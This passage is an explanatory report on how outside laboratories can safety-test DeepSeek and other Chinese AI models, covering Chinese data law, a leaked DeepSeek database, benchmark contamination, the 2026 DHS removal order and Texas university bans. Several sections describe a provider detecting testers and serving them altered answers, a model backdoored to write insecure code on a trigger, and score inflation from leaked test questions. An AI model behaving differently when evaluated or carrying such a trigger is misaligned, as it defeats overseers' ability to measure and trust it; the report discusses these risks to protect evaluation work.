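Article 35 of China's 2021 Data Security Law requires anyone who holds data to cooperate when police or state security agencies need it for national security or a criminal investigation, though the agencies must follow strict approval procedures. Article 48 sets a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for refusing. Article 36 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so a foreign laboratory that sued in its own country over a leaked benchmark might never see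 DeepSeek's logs.

The Cybersecurity Law, which also contains the real-name rule, requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies. This requirement was in Article 28 before the 2026 amendment and is probably in Article 30 now.

The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, offers some protection. It covers foreigners' data that a company handles in China (Article 3) and requires state bodies to stay within their legal powers and follow legal procedures (Article 34). But a company can process data without consent where a legal duty requires it (Article 13), and nobody has to inform the person whose data it is if the law requires secrecy (Articles 18 and 35).

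Chinese law gives the state a little less access to DeepSeek's servers than a common Western reading suggests, which is that it can see anything on them. Tech.co's *Is DeepSeek Safe?*, for example, says the Chinese government has the right to access American users' data. The laws tie the duty to cooperate to lawful work and, in the Data Security Law, to approval procedures. These limits may not matter much in practice, because no independent court has to approve a request first and the secrecy duty would stop a company from complaining in public.

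The Chinese government disputes this reading. In February 2025, after several countries restricted DeepSeek, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This denial does not rule out a demand for data under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, which would be legal in China.

There is no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese agency obtaining a particular user's data from DeepSeek. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but did not make the evidence public. Because of the secrecy duty, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence either way.

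The authorities are probably more likely to learn of a safety tester through DeepSeek itself. In its terms, DeepSeek says it will keep records of suspected illegal activity and report it, as China's 2023 rules on generative AI require.

### An open database and three regulators

The best-documented leak from DeepSeek came from a database that anyone could open without a password. In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz mapped DeepSeek's public web addresses and found the database within minutes. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from January 6, with chat history and API keys in plain text. A visitor could have taken full control of the database. Wiz reported the problem to DeepSeek, which promptly fixed it.

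DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, so if a laboratory tested R1 on the official service right away, its questions may have been in that table. Since Wiz found the database so quickly, others may have found it first. Someone with a stolen API key could also have sent requests in the laboratory's name. One mistake in early 2025 is weak evidence about DeepSeek's security in late 2026, but a single leak is enough to end the secrecy of a private test set.

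The Italian, South Korean and German actions against DeepSeek all began in 2025. Italy's data protection authority moved first, asking what data DeepSeek collected and whether the company stored it in China. Jitterbit reports that DeepSeek had 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, two days after asking, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. It does not appear to have lifted the order. DeepSeek seems to have changed its position on European law, since its current privacy policy gives legal grounds for processing Europeans' data and names a representative for the EU and Britain.

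South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended in February 2025. In April it reported that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the prompts, and the app returned to Korean app stores at the end of April. For testers, the finding about prompts may be the most important by any of the regulators, because it shows that questions sent to one Chinese AI developer reached a company owned by another.

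Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded in June 2025 that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' data to China, and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. European law required the two companies to review the report but let them decide whether to remove the app. Neither appears to have announced that it would.

These actions do little to protect a benchmark. Privacy law covers a test question only while DeepSeek can link it to a person, so once the company has removed the tester's name, a regulator has few grounds to object to how it uses the question. Governments have also acted on security grounds, and the 2026 order removing DeepSeek from US civilian agencies cites several of the same concerns. Separate American rules limit what personal data anyone may send to China.

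### When test questions become training data

Suppose a model can solve 40% of a laboratory's 500 private questions. The laboratory runs the test on the developer's API, and 100 of the questions get into the training data for the next model. If that model answers all 100 correctly and still solves 40% of the other 400, it scores 260 out of 500, or 52%. The laboratory would report a 12-point improvement that came only from the leaked questions. A safety score could rise in the same way.

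The developer could train on test questions by accident if it added its logs to the training data without checking whether they contain a benchmark. A developer that wanted to cheat would have only the questions, but it could hire experts to write the answers.

Chinese models tend to look weaker on private tests than on public ones. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. V4 Pro scored five percentage points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the public test SWE-bench Verified, and 16 points below it on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of moving programs from one language to another. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open-weight models in general were four to six months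 behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Training on test questions would produce this pattern, but other things could too. PortBench measures a different skill from SWE-bench Verified, and testers often run private tests through outside hosts that may serve the model badly. A developer could also get public benchmark questions from the internet, so these gaps are no evidence that it took them from its API logs. The gaps mainly show how much a tester would lose if a private benchmark became public.

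### Dangerous questions and answer keys

Some test questions are hazardous in themselves. A good biology test covers the steps at which amateurs usually fail, so anyone who reads the questions learns which steps those are. A cyber test may include a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. DeepSeek learns little from the model's answers, since it owns the model and could generate them itself, but the questions contain the knowledge of the laboratory's experts.

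The answer key is even more sensitive than the questions, and a tester can easily send it by accident. Many laboratories grade answers with an AI model, which they show both the correct answer and the answer being tested. If the tester grades with the same hosted service, the developer also receives the key. Running the grading model on a local machine prevents this.

DeepSeek's API terms also require customers to promise that their prompts contain nothing that would need an export license. A tester who sends controlled technical information could therefore breach both the contract and their own country's export law.

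### An operator that recognizes the test

A developer that recognizes a tester can give that tester different answers from those other users receive. It could add an instruction to be cautious to every request from a government network, pass those requests to a safer model, or tighten the filter for a single account. The questions might identify a tester even if the account does not, because a provider can recognize well-known test questions, a risk Cai and colleagues raised about dishonest resellers. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer has treated a safety tester this way.

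The nearest documented case involves an American company, Anthropic. In June 2026 it added filters to its new model, Claude Fable 5, that screened each prompt for content about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the filters affected independent tests. Flagged prompts were refused when sent through the API, but in Anthropic's own apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

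Anthropic's filters had a very large effect on some scores. Vals AI, a testing company, measured 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 could answer in place of a refusal, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. The filters were triggered by a prompt's subject, there was no sign that they singled out testers, and Anthropic did not hide them. But a developer that secretly applied such filters only to testers could change a safety score just as much.

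Comparing the hosted service with downloaded weights can't by itself show that DeepSeek treats a laboratory differently, because DeepSeek may be adding the same filter for every customer. To detect special treatment, the laboratory would need an ordinary customer to send some of the same requests. If DeepSeek refused 45 of 50 from the laboratory and 30 of the same 50 from the customer, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand tries. This is the only direct check for a closed model, but few customers would agree to send such requests under their own names, and both parties would need DeepSeek's permission.

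### Which risks are specific to China

Most of these risks come with any developer's API. Anthropic, an American company, required every Fable 5 user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. In response, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its private questions on the model, a precaution it might also have taken with DeepSeek.

The American developer OpenAI also owns much of FrontierMath, a famous benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the original questions and can see all of them except a holdout set of 50. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and had instructions not even to email the problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*,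 a post on LessWrong, says that most of them expected only Epoch AI to run the benchmark. They thought it possible but unlikely that a company would extract the questions from its API logs, and they hadn't expected a developer to receive the questions under a contract.

American authorities can demand stored prompts too. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted. The order became public and OpenAI fought it in court. A Chinese company could hardly do the same with a secret request from an intelligence agency. The secrecy duty and the lack of court approval are the main additional risks of a server in China. A foreign laboratory would also find it harder to enforce a contract in China. DeepSeek's API terms send disputes to a court in Hangzhou under Chinese law and cap compensation at what the customer has spent in the past 12 months.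 At the V4 Pro prices that CAISI listed in May 2026, the 500 requests cost about $1.90, so a new customer who had bought nothing else could recover at most that amount for a leaked benchmark.

### What each precaution leaves exposed

The safest precaution is to keep the questions off the developer's servers. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on cloud hardware and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Groups without that much hardware use an outside host that agrees not to keep data. According to the LessWrong analysis, Epoch AI does this to protect its private questions, as does METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete.

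Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that it ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on an outside hosting service, Fireworks, "for data security". Testers of closed models don't have this option. DeepSeek-V3.2 did as well on public benchmarks on Fireworks as it did on DeepSeek's own API. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI tested only a random 100 of the 290 private problems, which made the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide.

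A laboratory can send public questions to a hosted model without revealing any secrets, but the model may already have trained on them. The laboratory can instead write private questions and use each one on only one model. A set of 500 would be enough to test five new hosted models with 100 questions each. Each test would have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, compared with about four for the full set. The laboratory also couldn't compare the five models on the same questions, and the developer would still learn what kind of question to expect.

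ARC Prize uses both contracts and disposable questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report, describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The organization sends the "semi-private" set to commercial APIs, accepting that it may leak, and keeps the fully private set for its competition. Sending the fully private set to a closed model would end its secrecy, so the best-protected questions can't be used to test closed models.

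ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires every model provider to agree to retain no data. The foundation rarely verifies entries that would send tasks to an API it doesn't trust, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models usually score higher on the public tasks, so a smaller gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked, though this check can reveal a leak only after it has happened. The policy has no separate rule for Chinese developers, so presumably DeepSeek could qualify by signing the same agreement as OpenAI.

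A no-retention agreement is probably the most useful protection for testing a closed model, although the tester can't check whether the developer complies. The developer's computers still have to read each prompt to answer it, and an employee or a faulty logging system could copy it then. The agreement also wouldn't override a legal order to preserve data. But if the company does delete each prompt immediately, it has no stored prompts to hand over later or leave in an open database.

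Synthetic questions reveal little hazardous information if they leak. A tester can ask about a harmless bacterium instead of the pathogen of real concern, or plant a flaw in software written for the test. But the tester then has to argue that a model that helps with the harmless version would also help with the dangerous one, and a model might well refuse if the question named the pathogen. A developer can also learn the template behind a set of synthetic questions and train on thousands of variations.

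A separate account and a clean computer are cheap and worth having. They keep the laboratory's other files and passwords away from the service and limit the damage if someone steals the API key. They don't protect the questions, and they don't make the tester anonymous, since the payment and the pattern of requests can still identify them. Registering with false details would be a mistake, because DeepSeek's terms require accurate information and let it restrict an account it suspects of breaking this rule.

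Laboratories also have to be careful about what they publish. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a puzzle before they can read its test logs, to keep out programs that collect training data, and for FrontierMath it shows only the logs for public questions. But secrecy can make errors harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath to fix errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Outside mathematicians might have caught some of those errors sooner if they could have seen more than a dozen of the questions.

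The developer of a closed model wants to keep the weights secret, and the tester wants to keep the questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this kind of conflict a "mutual privacy problem". In principle, the two sides could put the model and the questions on a sealed computer that lets neither see the other's material and releases only the scores. The developer would have to cooperate, and both sides would have to trust the hardware. No Chinese developer appears to have offered this to foreign testers. The test would also cover only the model the developer loaded, which might differ from the one its customers use.

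## The 2026 US order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The order is dated July 24, 2026, but the public learned of it only on October 19. In April 2026, CAISI ran the V4 Pro weights on rented hardware to keep its private questions away from DeepSeek. A US government tester who wants to run the weights that way now probably needs another department's permission. Agencies could ask for exceptions, though DHS created none specifically for testing, and the deadline for asking was apparently September 22.

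### Earlier bans and bills

American agencies began blocking DeepSeek within days of the release of its R1 model in January 2025. The Navy told its members not to use the service for work or personal purposes, and NASA blocked it on agency devices. By March, bureaus of the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had told staff to keep it off government equipment. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, notes that agencies were then acting at their own discretion. Several states also restricted DeepSeek during this period, and Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) correctly predicted further restrictions.

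The Commerce ban did not stop CAISI from testing DeepSeek. CAISI published its first evaluation of the company's models in September 2025, about six months after the ban, and tested V4 Pro in spring 2026. Perhaps the department distinguished the DeepSeek app from downloaded weights on a test machine, or perhaps someone approved an exception. Commerce could do either quietly because it wrote the ban itself, but it has much less freedom with an order from DHS.

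Congress has been considering a ban for the whole executive branch since February 2025. The Senate version of the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the White House budget office would have 60 days after enactment to write standards for removing this software. Neither this bill nor its House counterpart appears to have become law by early December 2026. Because the bill covers an application or service, a laboratory could argue that it doesn't apply to model weights run without a connection to DeepSeek's servers.

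The DeepSeek bill is modeled on the No TikTok on Government Devices Act of December 2022. In that act, Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to allow exceptions for law enforcement, national security activities and "security researchers", and to make agencies document how they would reduce the risk of each permitted use. In its February 2023 guidance, OMB let agencies decide on these exceptions themselves but did not let any agency exempt itself entirely. The DeepSeek bill seems to keep the same three exceptions.

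"Security researchers" clearly describes people who study whether TikTok leaks data, but less clearly describes testers who ask a chatbot for a nerve agent recipe to see whether it refuses. CAISI could reasonably call its cyber tests security research, though it might need a different justification for its tests of biology or political censorship.

Another bill would affect testers much more widely. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the DHS order and said his No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). That would include Qwen, Kimi, GLM and Doubao. However, the bill as introduced in 2025 also has the clearest exception for testers, because it lets agency heads permit the use of a banned model for scientific research, evaluation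 or testing.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Exception a tester could use | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No TikTok on Government Devices Act | Law since December 2022 | Security researchers | The tester's own agency |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Apparently still a bill | Apparently the same | Depends on standards not yet written |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Apparently still a bill | Research, evaluation and testing | Head of the tester's agency |
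| DHS order on DeepSeek | In force | Any use with a "compelling justification" | A cybersecurity agency within DHS |

### How DHS came to issue the order

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude suppliers it considers a security risk. The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, made up of officials from several agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to the council, which reviews public and non-public information and may recommend excluding the supplier or removing its products. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defense agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.

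NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a seat on the council by law, so someone from NIST could have asked for a testing exception before DHS signed the order. There is no public record of whether anyone did. A January 2026 bill to reorganize the council would give the Commerce Department two members, including one from NIST (Office of Rep. Timmons, 2026).

The government had used the Act this way once before, against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), that order covered intelligence agencies and took effect on July 11, 2025, but the intelligence office did not publish it until September. The DeepSeek order stayed out of public view longer, for 87 days. DHS explained its reasons for the DeepSeek order, whereas the public entry for Acronis, reproduced in Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, only refers to information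 in a notice the government had sent to the company.

A company can challenge such an order in the federal appeals court in Washington, but DeepSeek would probably struggle to win. The court has already backed the Pentagon's removal of the American AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, relying on a broad reading of the 2018 Act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm advising contractors during that dispute, had described the government's power under the Act as "expansive". A tester who relies on a narrow reading of the DeepSeek order would probably have some difficulty in court too.

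### What agencies must do

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order as Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. Its text is in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, as an appendix to document 2026-21447. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) covers it in the most detail. Johnson dates Mullin's letter June 26, but Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) both give the release date as July 24.

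The order applies to civilian agencies in the executive branch but exempts their national security systems and the systems that hold the most tightly restricted intelligence, so a classified computer at a civilian agency may be outside it. Other rules can still apply to those systems. For example, Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek on national security systems used for intelligence. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

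Civilian agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including online marketplaces and lists of approved products. They must also remove these products from their systems immediately or seek an exception. Until they finish, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic, keep better logs and flag unusual activity.

The removal duty also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but DHS did not define "implementations". According to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), a machine-written audit of the six-page document, the word "weights" does not appear in the order. The audit also found three versions of the company's name, including "DeepSeek AG". AG is a German and Swiss form of company, so the name may be left over from the order against Acronis AG.

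### What might count as a DeepSeek implementation

The phrase surely covers an American chatbot that runs DeepSeek's weights. It probably also covers a model made by training those weights further. The American search company Perplexity did this with R1 to remove the model's political censorship, and published the result as R1 1776. An agency that used R1 1776 would never contact DeepSeek, but most of the numbers in the model would still be DeepSeek's work.

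The order's meaning is much less clear beyond these cases. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on an architecture very close to the one DeepSeek had publicly described for DeepSeek-V3, and Z.ai's GLM-5 uses one of DeepSeek's methods for processing long inputs. If copying a design counts as using an implementation, the order covers some of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors. If training on DeepSeek's answers also counts, the order could cover American models too, since Nvidia trained some of its Nemotron models partly on text generated by DeepSeek's R1.

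The order might also cover the software that testers use to run models. DeepSeek has published code that makes large models run faster, and vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, can use some of it. A tester could therefore be running DeepSeek code while testing a model from Meta. DHS is very unlikely to have meant to remove vLLM from every civilian agency, which is a good reason to prefer a narrow reading. But a cautious agency lawyer may tell staff to avoid anything doubtful until DHS explains the phrase.

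### One CAISI employee, four tests

Without an exception, the order bars a CAISI employee from sending the 500 harmful requests to V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API, because the employee would have to buy a service from DeepSeek, even if the price is low. It is less clear whether the order covers the free chat website. The employee wouldn't buy or install anything, so it is hard to say what the agency would have to remove. But DHS wants to prevent prompts from being sent to servers in China, and the Commerce Department's own ban on DeepSeek would apply on a government device anyway.

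If the employee instead downloads the V4 Pro weights and runs them on an agency computer, the order probably still applies. DeepSeek made the weights and distributes them under its own name, so "product" is a natural word for them. The 2018 Act covers software, and DHS warned that "the models themselves" may contain malware, a risk that website visitors don't face in the same way. The employee's best counterargument is that a free download isn't a procurement and that a file of numbers is neither an application nor a service. This argument might defeat the exclusion clause, but it is weak against the duty to remove products.

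Disconnecting the computer from the internet would make the test safer, but the order would still apply because the computer belongs to the agency. The order would probably also cover a rented cloud server, like the one CAISI used for V4 Pro, because federal information security law generally treats a system that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf as a federal system.

A standard clause in federal contracts forbids contractors to provide or use a banned product in performing the contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. A company that CAISI hired to test DeepSeek would break this clause even if it ran the test on its own machines, because it can't do the work without using DeepSeek. The clause seems to leave the company free to run DeepSeek for its other customers, but the National Law Review notes that regulators haven't settled what counts as prohibited "use".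 The rule has moved within the federal purchasing regulations, according to a summary of the changes by OPM, the government's personnel agency, so contractors may have trouble finding it.

A university or nonprofit with no federal contract can test DeepSeek for its own purposes and publish the results, which CAISI employees can read. UK AISI isn't subject to the order and has already published a joint assessment with CAISI. If UK AISI ran a DeepSeek model in London and sent CAISI only the scores, no DeepSeek product would enter a US agency's system. It is less clear whether CAISI could ask a university to run a test on its behalf under a grant or research agreement, since the test might count as CAISI's own.

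DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names, so the employee can normally test Qwen4-Max or Kimi K3.1 Pro without an exception. CAISI updated its assessment of Kimi K3 on August 12, nineteen days after the date of the order. Another company's model would be a problem only if it counted as a product "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights clearly would count, while one that borrowed an idea from DeepSeek's papers probably would not, though the wording is unclear.

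### The 60-day window

Bot Mutiny quotes the order as requiring any agency that wanted an exception to request it in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". The request had to include a compelling justification, such as the effect on functions critical to the agency's mission or on the national interest, and any other steps that would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, approves or rejects requests. Bot Mutiny mentions no deadline for CISA's reply.

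Sixty days from July 24 is September 22, almost four weeks before the public could read the order. This mattered less to CAISI than to outsiders, because agencies had presumably received the order in July. But a contractor or university partner that depended on a DeepSeek test had no chance to urge an agency to request an exception.

Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days against the July date. If the count started with publication on October 20, agencies would have until December 19. Johnson instead describes the rule as a requirement to submit requests 60 days in advance, which would let an agency ask at any time but require it to plan its test two months ahead. The quoted wording best fits the September deadline.

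That deadline suits an office that needs a few months to replace a piece of software, but not a testing body, which can't know in September which models it will want to test the following March. CAISI could have asked for a general exception covering future DeepSeek models. If it asked only about V4 Pro, or didn't ask, it may have no formal way to request access to the next model, though DHS could amend its order.

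CAISI would have had a strong case for being allowed to test DeepSeek, because such testing is plainly part of its mission under the AI Action Plan. It could also have offered to use isolated machines, downloaded weights and no personal data. CISA would have found it awkward to bar one part of the government from examining a model because another part considers it dangerous.

### Whether CAISI has stopped testing DeepSeek

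No public document shows whether CAISI requested an exception or whether CISA granted one. CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, asked DHS and CISA for more details about the order, but the article includes no reply.

CAISI also does not appear to have published a test of any DeepSeek model released since the order. One such model is V4 Flash 0731, whose name suggests it was released on July 31, one week after the order's date. The lack of a published test is only weak evidence that the order stopped CAISI from testing. CAISI has only ever published tests of some Chinese releases, and it may have considered the Flash model less important than a new flagship or tested it without publishing the results. If DeepSeek releases a much stronger model and CAISI publishes no test of it for several months, the order will be a more likely explanation.

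The order could also make CAISI's tests of other companies' models less informative. CAISI often compares a new Chinese model with earlier ones, and V4 Pro is an obvious choice. If CAISI had to delete V4 Pro's weights, it could still use the scores from April, but it couldn't run the model again with new tasks or software. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score shifted between two assessments in July, and a comparison of an old DeepSeek score with another model's new one could easily be off by as much.

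### The government's reasons

Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service: its servers in China, the powers of Chinese intelligence agencies and the personal data the service collects. DHS also warned that prompts from government staff could provide "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programs. Previous inspections and leaks make the worry about data reasonable. Johnson observes that some of DHS's privacy concerns could apply equally to American AI models.

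None of these reasons justifies removing weights from a computer that never contacts DeepSeek. To justify that, DHS relies mainly on its warning about malware and other vulnerabilities in the models. Near that warning, the order cites critical flaws that the security company NowSecure found in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but flaws in an app are very weak evidence of flaws in a file of weights.

Downloaded models can still be dangerous. The download may include code that runs when the user loads the model and could attack the computer. The weights are only numbers, but a developer could train a model to write insecure software when a prompt mentions a certain organization. Inspecting the file would not reveal this behavior. Someone would have to run the model on many prompts and examine the answers, which is the kind of work CAISI does.

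It is therefore strange that DHS apparently made no use of CAISI's work. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the order's footnotes cite neither of the two evaluations of DeepSeek models that CAISI had published through NIST. Those evaluations might not have supported the claim about malware, but they were the government's own evidence on how the models behave. DHS also didn't cite a joint advisory in which the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers, probably because the advisory came out in September 2026, after the order's July date.

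Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to the order, saying that Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing trade, and promised to protect the interests of Chinese companies. Neither the notice nor TechCrunch's report included a response from DeepSeek. Mao's criticism is weak for government prompts on Chinese servers, since most governments would worry about a rival power holding their officials' data. It is stronger against the undefined clause on third-party products.

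### A standing exception for testers

A standing exception would let CAISI test any DeepSeek model under fixed conditions without asking CISA each time. The best argument for it is speed. A 60-day wait for permission would be far longer than CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 took, and companies and individuals outside the government could be using the model throughout the wait. The order doesn't protect those users, so they need a public assessment even more.

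The results would also help DHS decide whether to keep, narrow or extend the order, because they would show what current DeepSeek models can do. If CAISI stops testing these models, the government will rely increasingly on evidence about old versions and whatever other laboratories choose to publish.

The main argument against a standing exception is that testers make mistakes. In the most useful tests, the model acts as an agent that runs programs and sometimes uses the internet, so a badly configured test machine could give a malicious model a way into other systems. An outside reviewer at CISA might notice the error. Other offices would probably ask for the same exception, and some would describe ordinary use of a cheap chatbot as "evaluation". The budget office had a similar worry in 2023 when it refused to allow agency-wide exceptions for TikTok.

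CAISI also has weaker alternatives. UK AISI and private laboratories can test DeepSeek, but they have their own priorities. The federal agencies that helped build CAISI's private benchmarks might not agree to share the questions with an outside group, and a foreign partner might never be able to run the most sensitive ones.

These objections are much weaker for downloaded weights than for the API. When the weights run on an isolated computer, no prompts reach China and a faulty model can do little damage. DHS could give CAISI permanent permission for such tests, on the condition that it notifies CISA before each one and that CISA can stop any that look unsafe. Prompts sent to DeepSeek's API would reach servers in China, so it makes sense for CISA to review those tests individually. If DeepSeek kept the weights of a future flagship model closed, CAISI could test it only through the API, with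 CISA reviewing each test.

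## Texas and other governments: bans that reach university researchers

The DHS order does not stop a university without federal contracts from testing DeepSeek, but a public university is part of a state government, which may have its own ban. Texas bars the products of all the best-known Chinese AI developers from state equipment, so a professor at Texas A&M, a public university, needs the university president's permission to send 500 harmful requests to Qwen4-Max from a work computer. Professors at private universities generally do not need such permission.

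### How the Texas list grew

Texas's bans began in December 2022, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to ban TikTok from their devices and networks, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party could use it to spy on Texans. The legislature put most of this order into law in May 2023. On January 31, 2025, Abbott extended the ban to DeepSeek and five other apps, as the Office of the Texas Governor announced in *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025).

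A year later the state added 26 more, including Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent were already on the list. In a letter that month, Abbott (2026) put Texas Cyber Command, a new state agency, in charge of adding technologies, so additions don't require a vote.

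The *Prohibited Technologies Security Policy* (2026) of Panola College, a public college in East Texas, reproduces the list as of February 2026. The list names 35 software companies and apps, along with "any subsidiary or affiliate" of a listed company. This includes BytePlus and the American subsidiary through which Alibaba sells Qwen, so Alibaba's willingness to accept American customers is of little help to Texas state employees.

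### Work computers, campus networks and personal phones

Texas universities must keep the listed products off their own devices and block them on their networks. The ban also covers personal devices that employees use for work. For example, the University of Texas at Arlington explained in a February 2025 notice that someone who checks work email on a personal phone may not install a prohibited app on it (UTA, 2025). At Panola, an employee who breaks the rules could lose their job.

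The rules are looser in some everyday situations. The Texas A&M University System's *Prohibited Technology FAQs* lets employees approve a work login on a phone that has a prohibited app, and does not restrict home networks. Students may keep such apps on their own phones, although the university may block those phones from its network. Students who also work for the university can't do that work on a device with a prohibited app.

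Whether a professor may run a safety test at home, on a laptop that never touches university email, depends on how the university defines work. Panola's definition centers on access to state data, accounts and systems, so the laptop might fall outside it. UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* counts "all UT-related work" as university business, which would normally include a professor's research. It is safest to ask the university before starting, especially if the university owns the test questions.

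Universities also disagree about whether the ban covers downloaded weights. In *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance*, McLarty (2025) told Texas A&M campuses that the state had not clarified this for DeepSeek. Because the list covers developers as well as apps, McLarty presumed it included all of DeepSeek's products and told campuses to keep the open model off their machines too. Texas A&M University's *Cloud Services and Research* repeated this to researchers in October 2025, but UT Austin's page lists "DeepSeek (app)".

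Texas A&M's reading fits the wording of the list better, but it restricts research much more. Downloading the weights normally frees a tester from the developer's rules, but under this reading a Texas A&M researcher can't run Kimi K3.1 Pro or Tencent's Hy4 on a university cluster without an exception.

### Getting permission in Texas

The exceptions for AI models are wider than those for TikTok. The 2023 law covers certain social media apps and allows exceptions only for law enforcement and information security. Chinese AI models come under the governor's directive, which lets the head of an agency or university approve other uses. Under Panola's policy, which follows the state's model text, approval requires a "specific business need", such as an investigation, or an emergency in which the state has to inform the public. The policy doesn't mention research. When UTA sent its notice, it was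 still waiting for the University of Texas System to answer its request for teaching and research exceptions.

The Texas A&M system's regulation *Covered Applications and Prohibited Technologies* (2026) allows an exception for "research in which a prohibited technology is critical to the project", if the university has approved a plan to protect its data and networks. It also allows one for information security work, which might cover a test of a model's hacking skills.

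Texas A&M University's *Prohibited Technologies* (2024) describes how a researcher applies for an exception. The researcher must explain why the project needs the product, which alternatives they considered and why those are inadequate. The information security office must approve the protection plan, and the researcher must notify a dean or department head and the research office. The president then decides personally, and the university reports the exception to the state. The exception lasts one year, and the approved device should have no other use and stay off the ordinary state network.

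A safety tester can easily answer the question about alternatives, because testing another model would not show how Qwen4-Max behaves. Timing is a bigger problem, because an application that passes through several offices could easily take longer than the eleven days Kimi K3 was closed. A laboratory that expects to test new Chinese models would do better to ask for a yearly exception covering several developers, although a university president may be reluctant to approve models that don't exist yet.

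Another Texas law, House Bill 127 of 2025, stops public universities from signing or renewing contracts for "testing, tutoring, or other education software" on a state list that includes Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, according to the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers*. "Testing" here almost certainly means student exams rather than tests of AI services, because the law is about education software.

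### The TikTok lawsuit

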